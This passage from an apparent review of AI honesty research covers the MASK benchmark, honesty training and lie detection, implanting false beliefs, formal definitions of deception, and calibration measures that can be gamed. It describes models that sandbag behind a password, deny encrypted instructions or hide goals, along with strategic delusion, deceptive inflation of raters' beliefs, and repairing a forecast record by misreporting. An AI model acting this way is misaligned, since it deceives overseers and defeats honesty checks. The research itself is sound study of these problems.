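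Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. A forum post about the benchmark, also called *The MASK Benchmark*, is more cautious because other versions of the honesty measure gave weaker negative correlations. The data therefore better support the claim that honesty does not improve with scale than the claim that it declines.

The researchers also checked whether the model agreed that the answers they counted as lies were lies. They took GPT-4o out of its assigned role and asked whether its earlier answer had been true. Excluding evasive answers, its replies matched the benchmark's verdict 83.6% of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from the model staying in character.

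### Anthropic's tests of honesty training and lie detection

Wang and colleagues studied five situations in which models lie. Two used the public version of Claude Sonnet 3.7. In one, it answered questions from MASK. In the other, it answered multiple-choice questions correctly when they were neutral but incorrectly when the user hinted at a harmful purpose. The other three used models trained to conceal something. One did its best on maths problems only when the prompt contained a password, one followed encrypted instructions while denying that it knew of any, and one pursued a goal that it would not admit to.

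The researchers trained the models on honest replies to unrelated prompts that encouraged deception. They used no labelled examples from these situations, because an overseer of a more knowledgeable system would have none. The training raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and also prompting the models to be honest raised it to 65%. Because the training supplied none of the answers, the improvement is also evidence that the models already knew them. Training and prompting together reached about 80% or more in three situations, but worked less well on the password model and worst on the model with a hidden goal.

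To detect lies, the researchers showed each model a transcript of its own answer and asked it to rate how likely the answer was to contain a falsehood. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random lie a higher rating than a random honest answer. The models averaged 0.82, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and honesty training with a suitable prompt raised the average to 0.88. Even models trained to lie often identified their own lies when asked in a separate context.

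Probes did less well. Earlier work had reported an AUROC of 0.96 for a probe on Llama 3.3 70B, but Wang and colleagues got about 0.70 with a similar set-up on Claude Haiku 3.5. They raised this to 0.82 by changing the set-up, but their probes still transferred poorly to the lies of the model with a hidden goal, so the researchers stopped pursuing the method.

The password model shows how uncertain the labels can be. It usually answers incorrectly, so it may believe its wrong answers or have no settled belief about them. When Wang and colleagues had the model write the user's next message after a solution, it called 77% of its incorrect solutions wrong, but also 40% of its correct ones. This suggests that the model has some awareness of its errors, but the result doesn't reliably separate lies from honest answers.

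Results from 2026 vary widely. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that in tests based on MASK, models gave in to pressure in about 83% of responses, with large differences between model families. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, lists MASK honesty rates of 95.4% for that model and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. By Ren and colleagues' figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoided lying in 73.4% of examples, though this rate may have been calculated differently. The improvement is large, but part of it could be specific to prompts like those in MASK. Wang and colleagues note that their honesty training resembles practices Anthropic already used, and that some of their training data resembles the benchmark.

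A model's lie rate can also fall for reasons unrelated to honesty. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reports a training method that halved the rate at which two models lied on held-out MASK questions when a persona pressed them to. Another version also produced low lie rates on one model, but 32% of that model's attempts to reason under pressure never finished, and about 10% of its replies answered a question it had invented.

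### When no belief can be found

Evans and colleagues object that a developer could evade an honesty test by building a system with no readable beliefs. Training could also produce such a system without anyone intending it, if the system earns more reward when it is free to lie and becoming hard to interpret helps it escape the test.

The procedure in MASK partly solves the problem of establishing what a model believes. An assessor needs only enough consistent answers to establish a belief about one question, not a theory of everything the model believes, and can set the question aside if the answers conflict. Ren and colleagues found that larger models gave consistent answers more often. But the measure cannot count a model as lying on a question it answers inconsistently, which leaves open the loophole that worries Evans and colleagues. They suggest narrowing it by certifying only systems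 whose honesty an assessor can verify. Developers would then be responsible for making their systems readable, but certification could become expensive, and developers might decline to take part.

### When a system believes the falsehood

The other objection is harder to answer. Suppose a developer rewards a system for stating a convenient falsehood and penalises it for stating anything it does not believe. The system can collect the reward and avoid the penalty by coming to believe the falsehood. A heavier penalty for dishonesty would discourage lying but would not prevent this. Evans and colleagues call the result strategic delusion. Training could cause it unintentionally, or a developer could induce it and then deploy the system where its false beliefs would mislead users most and hinder the system least. They thought this would be especially easy if someone could change a system's beliefs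 temporarily and on demand.

Checking reports against outcomes can catch some delusions. Suppose a system holds the convenient but false belief that an event has a 90% chance, when the real chance is 20%. Reporting 90% is then honest, but it adds (0.9 − 0.2)², or 0.49, to the expected Brier loss. If the penalty for that loss exceeds the reward from the falsehood, the system no longer benefits from the delusion. This check requires an observable outcome, which is missing in many of the cases that motivate the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, where a system knows something its overseers cannot check.

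A false belief can also show up in a model's other answers. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B and tested whether the model applied them in related tasks, defended them when challenged and represented them internally as it represents genuine knowledge. Prompts could make the model act on a false fact, but it often abandoned the fact when challenged. Training on thousands of invented documents that treated the fact as true worked much better. A model trained to believe that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, rather than the correct 350°F, used the wrong temperature in code for a smart oven. Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. One model used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. An auditor who asks about a claim in several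 ways therefore has some chance of exposing a crude false belief, but less chance of exposing a plausible one that the model has absorbed thoroughly.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, came close to producing the temporary beliefs that Evans and colleagues feared, though their aim was to make safety tests more realistic. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by a label stating its fact. They then put new false facts in the label and measured the share of responses that acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, this share rose from 9% for the original model to 86% after training on 10,000 facts. They also used a method that translates a model's intermediate activations into words. Words such as "false" or "wrong" were about as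 rare when the trained model used a labelled falsehood as when it recalled true facts.

The beliefs were still weaker than those implanted by training on a single fact, and more of them gave way when a user pushed back. An auditor who could remove the label and ask again would probably also get the original answer, because the training included ordinary questions without a fact to keep the model's behavior on them unchanged. The two answers would contradict each other, but that wouldn't settle whether the first was a lie. Wang and colleagues allow that a model may genuinely hold different beliefs in different contexts, with neither being its "real" belief. An assessor would then have to decide whether to judge the model by the belief it holds with the label or the one it holds without it.

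Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for acting on the facts without mentioning the label, which raised its scores on some tests to the level of models trained on a single fact. They warn that this reward closely matched their measure of belief, so the higher scores may not reflect deeper belief. A developer who trains a system to pass an honesty test faces the same problem, because the system may learn to produce whatever behavior is scored as belief.

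## The case for judging reports by what they do to the listener

An honest and accurate report can still leave its listener with a false belief. On the listener-based view, deception is wrong because it causes false beliefs that people then act on, for example by buying a harmful product or voting for the wrong candidate. A test that ignores the listener can therefore pass a report that causes the harm the test was meant to prevent.

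### True statements and false beliefs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* describes two true statements that produce false beliefs. Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Pavel truthfully tells Trofim that he is going to Pinsk, knowing that Trofim distrusts him and will conclude that he is going to Minsk. Many philosophers would say that Pavel deceived Trofim, while Steffi only misled Paul, because she did not intend the mistake.

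*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) argues that a standard for AI should cover both cases. It calls a statement deceptive about a question if it tends to move the listener away from the belief she would endorse with all the available information and enough time to think. Suppose she now gives an event a 50% chance but would settle on 70% under those conditions. A statement that moves her to 40% or 95% is deceptive because she ends up further from 70% than she began, while one that moves her to 85% is not, because she ends up closer.

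Tarsney compares the listener's belief with her own considered view, not with the truth, because he does not want developers or regulators to decide what people ought to believe. A system that aimed only to give people correct beliefs might hide evidence of a vaccine's side effects so that they keep believing, rightly, that vaccines are generally safe.

Tarsney also doubts that a ban on negligent falsehoods protects listeners well enough, even with the follow-up questions that Evans and colleagues recommend. People who receive advertisements or campaign messages often cannot ask follow-up questions, and a capable system could discourage the right ones by winning trust it does not deserve. He points out that a system able to persuade voters to support an authoritarian is dangerous whatever beliefs or other internal states it has.

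### Deception in a causal game

Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors proposed a definition that combines the listener's false belief with the speaker's purpose. They state it for structural causal games, which are diagrams of what each player knows and what each decision affects, together with probabilities and payoffs. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it, a speaker deceives a listener about a proposition if:

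1. the speaker intentionally causes the listener's decision;
2. the listener has a false belief about the proposition;
3. the speaker does not believe the proposition.

Belief and intention are both defined by behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the proposition was false. It intends an outcome if the outcome was its reason for choosing its policy, meaning that it would have been willing to choose another policy if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway.

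Their example is a war game. The speaker is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the speaker knows which. It either defends or retreats. The listener sees this and decides whether to attack. The listener earns 1 for attacking a weak speaker or sparing a strong one, and 0 otherwise. The speaker earns 2 if the listener does not attack, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

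Suppose the listener attacks only speakers that retreat. A weak speaker then earns 1 by retreating and 2 by defending, so it defends, as a strong one does. The listener sees every speaker defend and does best not to attack, since nine in ten are strong. Neither player can gain by changing its policy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

When the speaker is weak, all three conditions hold. The listener holds back, as it would if it had observed a strong speaker, and it would have attacked if it had observed a weak one, so it falsely believes that the speaker is strong. If the listener were certain not to attack, the weak speaker would retreat and earn 3 instead of 2, so it defended in order to prevent an attack. Finally, the speaker defends whatever its type, so by the behavioural test it does not believe that it is strong. The deceptive policy raises the speaker's average payoff from 2.8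 to 2.9 and lowers the listener's from 1 to 0.9, compared with the honest policy of retreating when weak.

"Defend" would pass a calibration check here. Nine in ten speakers that defend are strong, so the signal is calibrated if it is read as a report that the speaker is strong with probability 90%. A listener who knows these odds is rightly 90% sure that the speaker is strong. Under the causal definition, that listener still counts as having a false belief in one case in ten, because the definition infers belief from action, and in this game a listener who is 90% sure acts just like one who is certain.

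### The belief that should have been induced

Eilat and Neeman (2023), two economists, measure deception by comparing two beliefs in *Communication with endogenous deception costs*. Suppose the listener expects the speaker to send message m in a given situation, and the speaker sends m′ instead. The speaker then pays a cost of

α × d(belief after m′, belief after m),

where d is a distance between beliefs and α sets how heavily deception weighs on the speaker. A lie that nobody believes costs nothing. If Alice and Bob are standing outdoors at midday and Alice tells him it is midnight, she has lied, but Bob's belief about the time has not changed.

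They illustrate the penalty with a listener who must decide whether to act. Acting is right in one case in three, and the listener acts only if the chance that it is right is at least one half. The speaker earns 1 whenever the listener acts. Without a penalty for deception, the speaker would always recommend acting, so the listener would ignore the recommendation and never act, and the speaker would earn nothing. Now suppose the penalty equals the change that deception makes in the listener's probability. Recommending action when it is wrong moves that probability from 0 to 1, so the penalty of 1 cancels the gain of 1 and the speaker has no reason to deceive. Because the listener can now trust the recommendation, the speaker earns one third on average, which is more than it earned without the penalty.

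This definition and the causal one give opposite verdicts on the war game. The listener expects every speaker to defend. After seeing a weak speaker defend, it holds the 90% belief it should hold after that signal, so the distance is zero and the speaker hasn't deceived it. Eilat and Neeman's standard permits any vagueness that the listener expects. The causal definition compares the listener's belief with the speaker's actual type. Two assessors can therefore agree on what a listener believes and still disagree about whether the speaker deceived it.

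Guo and Shmaya, whose audit of a property website used only labels and sales, also model a penalty for misreporting, which depends on the gap between the speaker's stated forecast and the truth. In Eilat and Neeman's model, messages have no literal meaning, so calculating the penalty requires knowing what the listener would have believed after each possible message.

### One forecast, three listeners

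The earlier weather example, in which tomorrow matches today with probability 0.8, shows what a listener-based test can detect. Today is wet, and the speaker, who has no other information, reports an 80% chance of rain tomorrow. The report is honest, and over many days such reports are calibrated.

The first listener has also seen that today is wet and already believes there is an 80% chance of rain. She wrongly assumes that the forecast comes from satellite images and is independent of what she has seen. Her own evidence supports odds of 4 to 1 on rain, and she treats the forecast as a second piece of evidence of the same strength. She multiplies the two and gets 16 to 1, or 94%, so the report has moved her from the right probability to a wrong one.

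The second listener has just arrived from abroad and does not know today's weather. He starts at 50%, the long-run share of wet days, takes the forecast at face value and ends up at 80%. The third has seen today's weather and knows the forecast is based only on that, so she stays at 80%. The table gives each listener's error as the squared distance from 80%. The belief's expected Brier score exceeds 0.16, the expected score of a correct 80% belief, by this amount.

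| Listener | Belief before | Belief after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the evidence twice | 80% | 94% | 0 | 0.02 |
| Does not know today's weather | 50% | 80% | 0.09 | 0 |
| Knows the basis of the forecast | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0 |

By Tarsney's definition, the report is deceptive for the first listener but not for the other two. The error can lead to a bad decision. Suppose the first listener is organising an outdoor concert and should cancel only if the chance of rain is at least 90%. Without the forecast she would have gone ahead, but after hearing it she cancels.

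A defender of calibration can reply that the speaker did nothing wrong. Calibration protects people who take a report at face value and have no other information, and this listener met neither condition. But many real listeners have other information, and few know exactly what information a forecast already reflects.

The speaker could leave the first listener with the right belief by reporting 50%, which she would treat as no evidence either way. That report would be dishonest, raise the speaker's expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.25, and leave the newcomer at 50%. The verdict on a public forecast depends on who is listening. If the audience contains only the first two kinds of listener, the honest report increases the average error when more than about 82% of them count the evidence twice.

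A better solution is to add that the forecast is based only on today's weather. This corrects the first listener without harming the second. Tarsney proposes something similar on a large scale, in which separate AI systems attach context to statements that might mislead. Those systems would still need a way to identify which misunderstandings to correct.

### When the model of the listener is wrong

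An assessor can avoid modelling listeners by measuring their beliefs. Tarsney describes an experiment that would compare what people believe before and after reading a system's output with what they endorse after careful study. He estimates that evaluating even one model would take at least thousands of hours of human work. Companies and campaigns can cheaply produce customised versions of a model, so he concludes that AI systems would have to do much of the assessment. These systems would have to predict how people respond, and their predictions could be wrong.

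Sahbane and colleagues' algorithm for detecting deception takes the listener's policy as an input. In the war game, they fix it at the equilibrium policy of attacking only speakers that retreat. If the real listener never attacks anyone, a weak speaker that defends has not affected the listener's decision, so defending no longer counts as deception.

Sahbane and colleagues also tested a training method that removes the speaker's influence on the listener. It produced the honest policy in the war game. In their second game, which has three equally likely values, the speaker earns a reward only by affecting the listener's guess about which one is correct, so it learned nothing when the method removed that influence. A method called shielding, which rejects any policy that the detection algorithm finds deceptive, produced the best honest policy in both games. Both are toy games, and the algorithm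 checks every possible situation, which could be impractical in larger games.

Work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards behaviour that people rate highly, shows how much a listener's beliefs can matter. The standard method assumes that raters see everything the model does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who see only part of it. In one simulation, an assistant has to install the software package NumPy, and the rater sees only a log. The log is empty both when the assistant installs the package successfully with default settings and when it skips the installation. The assistant can instead prove success by producing a long log, which the rater would rather not read.

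When the simulated rater thought there was a 0.9 probability that an empty log meant success, standard training taught the assistant to skip the installation. When the probability was 0.1, the assistant learned to produce the long log. The best policy in both cases was to install the package with default settings, and the assistant learned this when the training method accounted for the rater's actual beliefs.

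Lang and colleagues call the first kind of failure deceptive inflation, in which raters overestimate performance more, which makes the assistant look better. They call the second overjustification, in which the assistant sacrifices real performance so that raters underestimate it less. They prove that at least one of these must occur whenever standard training produces a policy that is not truly optimal in place of one that is, provided that what happened fully determines what the rater sees.

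Knowing the rater's beliefs does not always solve the problem. In another simulation, the assistant could hide error messages while installing graphics software. A successful installation produced the same log whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors, so the ratings could not show how much the rater minded the suppression. Training that accounted for the rater's beliefs still led the assistant to hide errors in one of two settings. In the other, the training found the best policy, but Lang and colleagues attribute that to luck.

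How accurate a model of the listener must be depends on what else is assumed. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors about a rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred goals, but only if perfect knowledge of those beliefs would leave no ambiguity. In a broader analysis, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) construct small biases in human behaviour that lead to arbitrarily large errors about what people want. They also show that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error about what people want grows at most in proportion to the error in the model.

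*Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which a program inferred people's goals from their choices. Wrong assumptions about how people choose can make these inferences less accurate than the irrationality itself does. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a nearby reward because they cannot see a larger one further away. A program that assumes they can see both will conclude that they value the nearby reward more than they do. This evidence is indirect, because the simulations concern what people want and a test for deception concerns what they believe. But both depend on a model that connects what people see with what they think and do.

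The most ambitious response is to use a model that is only roughly right. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes rewarded the hand for being in front of the ball, because they thought it had grasped it. A developer who knew what the evaluators believed could treat the reward as approval of grasping. Lang and Forré concede that nobody can specify human beliefs exactly, or even list the features of a situation that people think about. They show mathematically that a broader model can sometimes replace the exact one, provided it can represent every set of values and pattern of feedback compatible with the exact model. Their proposal for building such a model from existing AI systems is preliminary.

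### Which false beliefs count

Even a perfect model of every listener would leave another problem, because almost every statement misleads someone about something. Some people who hear of an 80% chance of rain will expect rain for 80% of the day, and others over 80% of the city. If causing any false belief counts as deception, every public forecast is deceptive. Tarsney avoids part of this problem by defining deception in terms of how a statement tends to affect beliefs about a particular question, but someone still has to choose the questions and the audience.

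The usual reply is that only intended false beliefs count. The forecaster would issue the same forecast even if the confused listeners were certain to be confused anyway, so their confusion was not a reason for it. But Pavel would have had no need to mention Pinsk if Trofim had already been certain to believe he was going to Minsk. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention this way, by the specific outcomes that give an agent its reasons for choosing a policy. It criticises an earlier definition because it makes an algorithm's intentions depend on a lucky event that the algorithm cannot influence.

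Many definitions of AI deception include a purpose. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome, so a failed attempt counts too. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) instead describes systems that induce false beliefs to benefit themselves.

The causal-game definition of deception excludes fewer cases than it might appear to, because the speaker must intend the listener's decision but need not intend the false belief. Suppose a teacher tells her pupils that the Earth is a perfect sphere so that they will use a simple formula for its circumference. She intends their choice of formula, and they act on a false belief that she does not share. She appears to meet all three conditions, although few people would call her a deceiver.

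Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, gives a stricter definition, under which the speaker must believe that the proposition is false, want the listener to believe it, and act as it does because it thinks this will produce that belief. The teacher is not deceiving her pupils if she would be just as happy for them to treat the sphere as an approximation. Berger uses "belief" and "desire" broadly, for any internal states that guide behaviour in the right way, so even a thermostat has very limited versions of them. He argues that definitions based only on behaviour and its effects include simple, less dangerous forms of deception and give researchers little guidance on what to look for inside a model. Tarsney would answer that the listener suffers the same harm whether or not the speaker has these beliefs and desires.

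Adding intention reduces false positives, but an assessor then has to investigate the speaker as well as the listener. Definitions that include intention can also disagree about the same case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Michael, who convinces Gertrude that a dangerous bridge is safe when he has no idea whether it is. Under Berger's definition, Michael has not strategically deceived her, because he does not believe that the bridge is unsafe. The causal-game definition can count him as a deceiver, since it requires only that he not believe what he led her to believe. Neither definition covers a speaker that has come to sincerely believe the bridge is safe because the belief is convenient.

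## Does good calibration show that a speaker reports its beliefs?

A speaker can be well calibrated without believing its reports, and even without knowing anything about the events. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that a speaker who picks its reports partly at random can stay calibrated in the long run on any sequence of events.

### Passing the test without knowing anything

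Foster and Vohra treat forecasting as a game against an imaginary opponent, Nature, which chooses the weather. Nature can prevent a speaker that never randomises from being calibrated. In Philip Dawid's 1985 example, it rains on every day with a forecast below 50% and stays dry on every other day, so each report is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. Nature can do this only if it knows the report before it chooses the weather, and a random draw hides the report. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, note that researchers often model Nature as an opponent that sees everything the forecaster does except its randomisation.

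According to *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, psychologists check calibration by sorting a person's forecasts into ten bins, from 0–10% to 90–100%, and comparing each bin's midpoint with how often the event occurred after forecasts in that bin. A speaker who knows nothing about the weather can pass this check by keeping a tally for each bin, with the help of random draws.

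Each morning, the speaker looks for a bin that it has never used, or one where the frequency of rain so far lies within the bin's limits. If it finds one, it reports that bin's midpoint. Otherwise, the frequency in every bin lies outside the bin's limits. Rain can't have fallen on fewer than 0% of the days in the bottom bin, so it must have fallen too often there, and by the same reasoning too seldom in the top bin. So there must be two neighbouring bins where it has rained too often in the lower one and too seldom in the upper one. The speaker chooses between these two at random.

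Suppose the speaker has used the 60–70% bin on 20 days, 16 of them wet, and the 70–80% bin on 20 days, 11 of them wet. At the limit of 70% that the bins share, each should have had 14 wet days, so the lower bin has 2 too many and the upper bin 3 too few. The speaker reports 65% with probability 0.6 and 75% with probability 0.4, which gives the bin with the smaller miss the larger chance. Now add up the squares of all the misses. If it rains, the expected change in this total is

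0.6 × (2.3² − 2²) + 0.4 × (2.7² − 3²) = 0.09,

and if it stays dry, the expected change is

0.6 × (1.3² − 2²) + 0.4 × (3.7² − 3²) = 0.49.

The probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 make the large terms cancel in both cases, leaving only a small increase. The expected increase is at most 1 a day, whatever the weather. After T days the expected total is therefore at most T, and the expected miss in any bin is at most √T days. Over 10,000 days that is 100 days, or 1% of the record. With narrower bins and a longer record, the speaker can get as close to perfect calibration as it likes.

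Sergiu Hart found a different proof, which also explains why many stricter tests fail. Qiao and Zhao (2025) describe it in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*. Suppose the speaker knew the rule, possibly a random one, by which Nature chose the weather. It could then work out each day's probability, round it to one of a fixed list of values, and pass. Because both sides have finitely many strategies, the minimax theorem of game theory implies that, even without knowing the rule, the speaker has a single random strategy that does as well whichever rule Nature uses.

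This argument applies to many tests besides calibration. In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni showed that if a test lasts a fixed number of days and almost always passes a speaker who states the true probabilities, an ignorant speaker can pass it with nearly the same probability. Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni later extended the result to tests with no fixed end, provided that any rejection comes at a definite date and depends only on forecasts made by then. A tester can avoid these results by requiring a complete theory in advance, including what the speaker would forecast after weather that never occurs. There are tests of this kind that an ignorant speaker cannot reliably pass.

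These theorems show that an ignorant speaker can be well calibrated, so an assessor cannot infer knowledge from calibration alone. They don't imply that calibrated speakers are usually ignorant.

### Repairing a record

A speaker that knows the probabilities may be able to improve its calibration by misreporting them. Suppose it has reported a 50% chance of rain on ten days and it rained on seven. It thinks rain is only 20% likely on each of the next four days. If it reports 50% on those days too and all four are dry, it will have rained on 7 of the 14 days with a 50% forecast, which is perfect calibration.

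An honest speaker would have reported 20% on the last four days. There would still have been two more wet days than its 50% reports implied, and 0.8 fewer than its 20% reports implied, since four days at 20% should bring 0.8 wet days on average. The total miss is 2.8 days in 14, a calibration error of 0.2. The dishonest speaker couldn't count on four dry days in a row, which had only a 41% chance. But its expected error was still 0.06, compared with 0.19 for the honest speaker. Under the Brier score, each misreport raises the expected loss by (0.5 − 0.2)², or 0.09.

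*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the speaker can make such repairs with certainty. The events come in blocks of three: a fair coin toss, an event that never happens and an event that always happens. An honest speaker reports 50%, 0% and 100%. Its only calibration error comes from luck with the coin. Over 100 blocks, the number of heads typically differs from 50 by about four. A strategic speaker also reports 50% for the coin, but after heads it reports 50% for the impossible event too, and after tails it does the same for the certain one. Exactly half of its 50% reports then come true, so its calibration error is zero. However, its average Brier score is 0.167, twice the honest speaker's 0.083.

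Haghtalab and colleagues also show that the problem extends beyond contrived sequences to every series of independent events whose probabilities stay clear of 0% and 100%. They use the smooth calibration error, which treats nearby reports such as 60% and 59.9% almost alike. Over T such events, an honest speaker has a total error of order √T, while a strategic speaker who knows the same probabilities can keep its total error down to some power of the logarithm of T. For a million events, √T is 1,000 and the natural logarithm of T is about 14, although the power and the constants also matter.

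These errors are totals, and the honest speaker's average error still shrinks towards zero as the record grows, roughly as 1/√T. An assessor who only wants to reject badly miscalibrated speakers will therefore not reject an honest one for long. The incentive matters when an assessor ranks good speakers by calibration error, or when a developer trains a system to minimise that error.

### When the base rate beats the truth

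The repairs above require a speaker who sees each outcome before making its next report. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, give an example in which the speaker makes all its reports at once. Each case has its own probability, drawn at random between one third and two thirds. An honest speaker gives a different report for every case, so each report forms a group of one, in which the event's frequency is either 0 or 1. The honest speaker's calibration error is therefore at least 1/3, and averages about 0.48. A speaker who reports 50% every time has a single group, and over 100 cases its error averages about 0.04.

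A speaker who always reports 51% would also beat the honest one, even though its reports are slightly miscalibrated and the honest reports are not. Hartline and colleagues prove more generally that replacing every report with the average of all the reports never increases the error under the standard calibration measures, including the smooth calibration error, whatever the outcomes.

Grouping nearby reports into bins reduces the problem but does not remove it. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, consider a speaker whose honest reports are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. With m bins and n cases, chance alone gives this speaker a calibration error of order √(m/n). A speaker who always reports 50% uses only one bin, so its error is of order √(1/n). With ten bins, the honest speaker's error is about three times as large.

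The choice of bins can also change which systems look best. Lu and colleagues trained a small image classifier on different subsets of its training data and tested the resulting versions on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of labelled pictures. When they switched from 5 bins to 2,000, the relation between the usual calibration error and predictive quality reversed. The relation stayed much the same when they used their own calibration errors, which are designed to reward honesty.

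### Measures that reward honesty

Proper scores already reward honesty, but Haghtalab and colleagues point out that these scores can't serve as calibration measures. A speaker who correctly gives every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads has a Brier score of 0.25 no matter how many tosses it predicts, while a calibration measure should approach zero. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore looked for a measure that approaches zero for accurate reports, stays high for inaccurate ones and gives the speaker little to gain from misreporting.

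Their solution is to keep each event in the record with probability one half and compute the smooth calibration error on the events that remain, averaging over all possible selections. The speaker can no longer balance past errors exactly, because it doesn't know which of them will count. In the 14-day example, applying this procedure to the plain calibration error raises the repaired record's average total miss from 0 to about 0.7 days and lowers the honest record's from 2.8 to about 1.5. Misreporting still lowers the error, but by much less. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that under their measure an honest speaker's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest any strategy could achieve.

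Hartline and colleagues remove the incentive altogether for reports made in one batch. For each boundary between 0 and 1, their measure divides the reports into those below it and the rest, adds up the differences between reports and outcomes in each group, and squares each sum. It then adds the two squares, divides by T² and averages the results over all boundaries.

The proof relies on the fact that the variances of independent events add up. Write p for the speaker's belief about each case. For a group B of cases, the expected squared sum is

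(sum of r − p over B)² + sum of p(1 − p) over B.

Misreporting can change who is in which group, but the second terms always add up to the same total. Honest reports make the first term zero in every group, so no misreport can do better. The usual squared calibration error lacks this property because it divides each squared sum by the size of the group. If all cases are equally uncertain, a speaker with ten equal groups then has ten times as much expected error from chance as a speaker with one group, so a speaker can lower its expected error by pooling groups.

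The new measure assumes that outcomes are independent and that the speaker sees none of them until it has finished reporting, so it does not protect against repairs. It also gives very little credit for informativeness. The table shows its results for 1,000 independent cases, half with a true probability of 80% and half with 20%.

| Speaker | Reports | Expected two-bin error | Expected Brier score |
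|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80% / 20% | 0.00016 | 0.16 |
| Pooling | 60% / 40% | 0.00024 | 0.24 |
| Constant | 50% | 0.00025 | 0.25 |
| Overstating | 100% / 0% | 0.020 | 0.20 |

For calibrated speakers, the expected two-bin error is the expected Brier score divided by the number of cases. The measure therefore ranks them correctly on average, but by margins that shrink toward zero as the sample grows. The constant speaker's error varies by about 0.00035 from one sample to the next, several times the average gap between its error and the honest speaker's. These figures also average over the cases that might come up. Once the cases are fixed, a speaker who always reports the exact average probability of those cases ties with the honest speaker.

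Lu and colleagues extend the method to questions with several possible answers. Confidence calibration checks only the probability a system gives to its top answer, so a system can sometimes score better by misreporting its beliefs. Suppose a system thinks one answer has a 50% chance and ten others have 5% each. If the assessor squares the error on this one question, an honest report has an expected error of 0.25. The system could instead report almost equal probabilities, with one of the unlikely answers just ahead at about 9%. Its expected error would then be only 0.05, because it would be nearly right about the low chance that its top answer is correct. Lu and colleagues correct this flaw by adding a small penalty for wrong top answers. The penalty shrinks as the number of questions grows.

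### Measures based on listeners' decisions

An assessor may care less about the exact error than about whether listeners can safely act on the reports. Qiao and Zhao examine a measure from earlier work, U-Calibration, that tests this. Its error is the largest regret that any listener who trusts the reports could have, where regret is how much better the listener would have done by repeating the best single action throughout.

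Honesty is best for each listener on its own, since each one corresponds to a proper scoring rule. But the measure is the regret of whichever listener is worst off once the outcomes are known, and a speaker can lower the expected value of that regret by exaggerating its uncertainty. In Qiao and Zhao's example, the chance of rain is 20% each day in the first half of the record and 80% in the second half, and the speaker does better by reporting 40% and 60% instead.

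Suppose the speaker is honest and it happens to rain on 22% of the days in the first half. A listener who acts only when the chance is at least 21% would have done better by acting every day, and this bad luck counts against the speaker. If the speaker had reported 40%, the same listener would have acted every day and had no regret. The exaggerated report hurts listeners with a threshold of 30%, because they act when they shouldn't. But it rains on about half of all days, so acting every day is also their best repeated action, and their loss doesn't show up in the comparison. Over T days, honesty leaves an error of order √T, while exaggeration makes the expected error exponentially small.

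Qiao and Zhao also prove that no measure can at once give a small error to someone who reports 50% for fair coins, limit the regret of every trusting listener, and come anywhere close to rewarding honesty on every process. Their counterexample uses probabilities of rain extremely close to 50%. The first is the midpoint of a narrow interval. After each day, the interval shrinks to its upper half if it rained and its lower half if it did not, and the next probability is the new midpoint. At the end, some threshold lies above every wet day's forecast and below every dry day's. A listener who happened to use that threshold would have been wrong every day by following honest forecasts, but would have done about as well as possible if the speaker had always reported 50%.

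Such precise probabilities are unlikely outside a proof, and Qiao and Zhao show that a little random variation in them largely removes the conflict. They propose a measure called step calibration. For each threshold, it adds up the differences between outcomes and reports on the days when the report was at or below that threshold. The speaker's error is the largest of these totals in size. Exaggerating uncertainty no longer helps the speaker. In the example above, reporting 40% when the chance is 20% would produce an error of about a tenth of the number of days. If the assessor also selects events at random, an honest speaker's error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible when events are independent. For other processes, the factor depends on how much the probabilities vary. The measure still limits the regret of every listener who trusts the reports.

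### The limit for forecasts made one at a time

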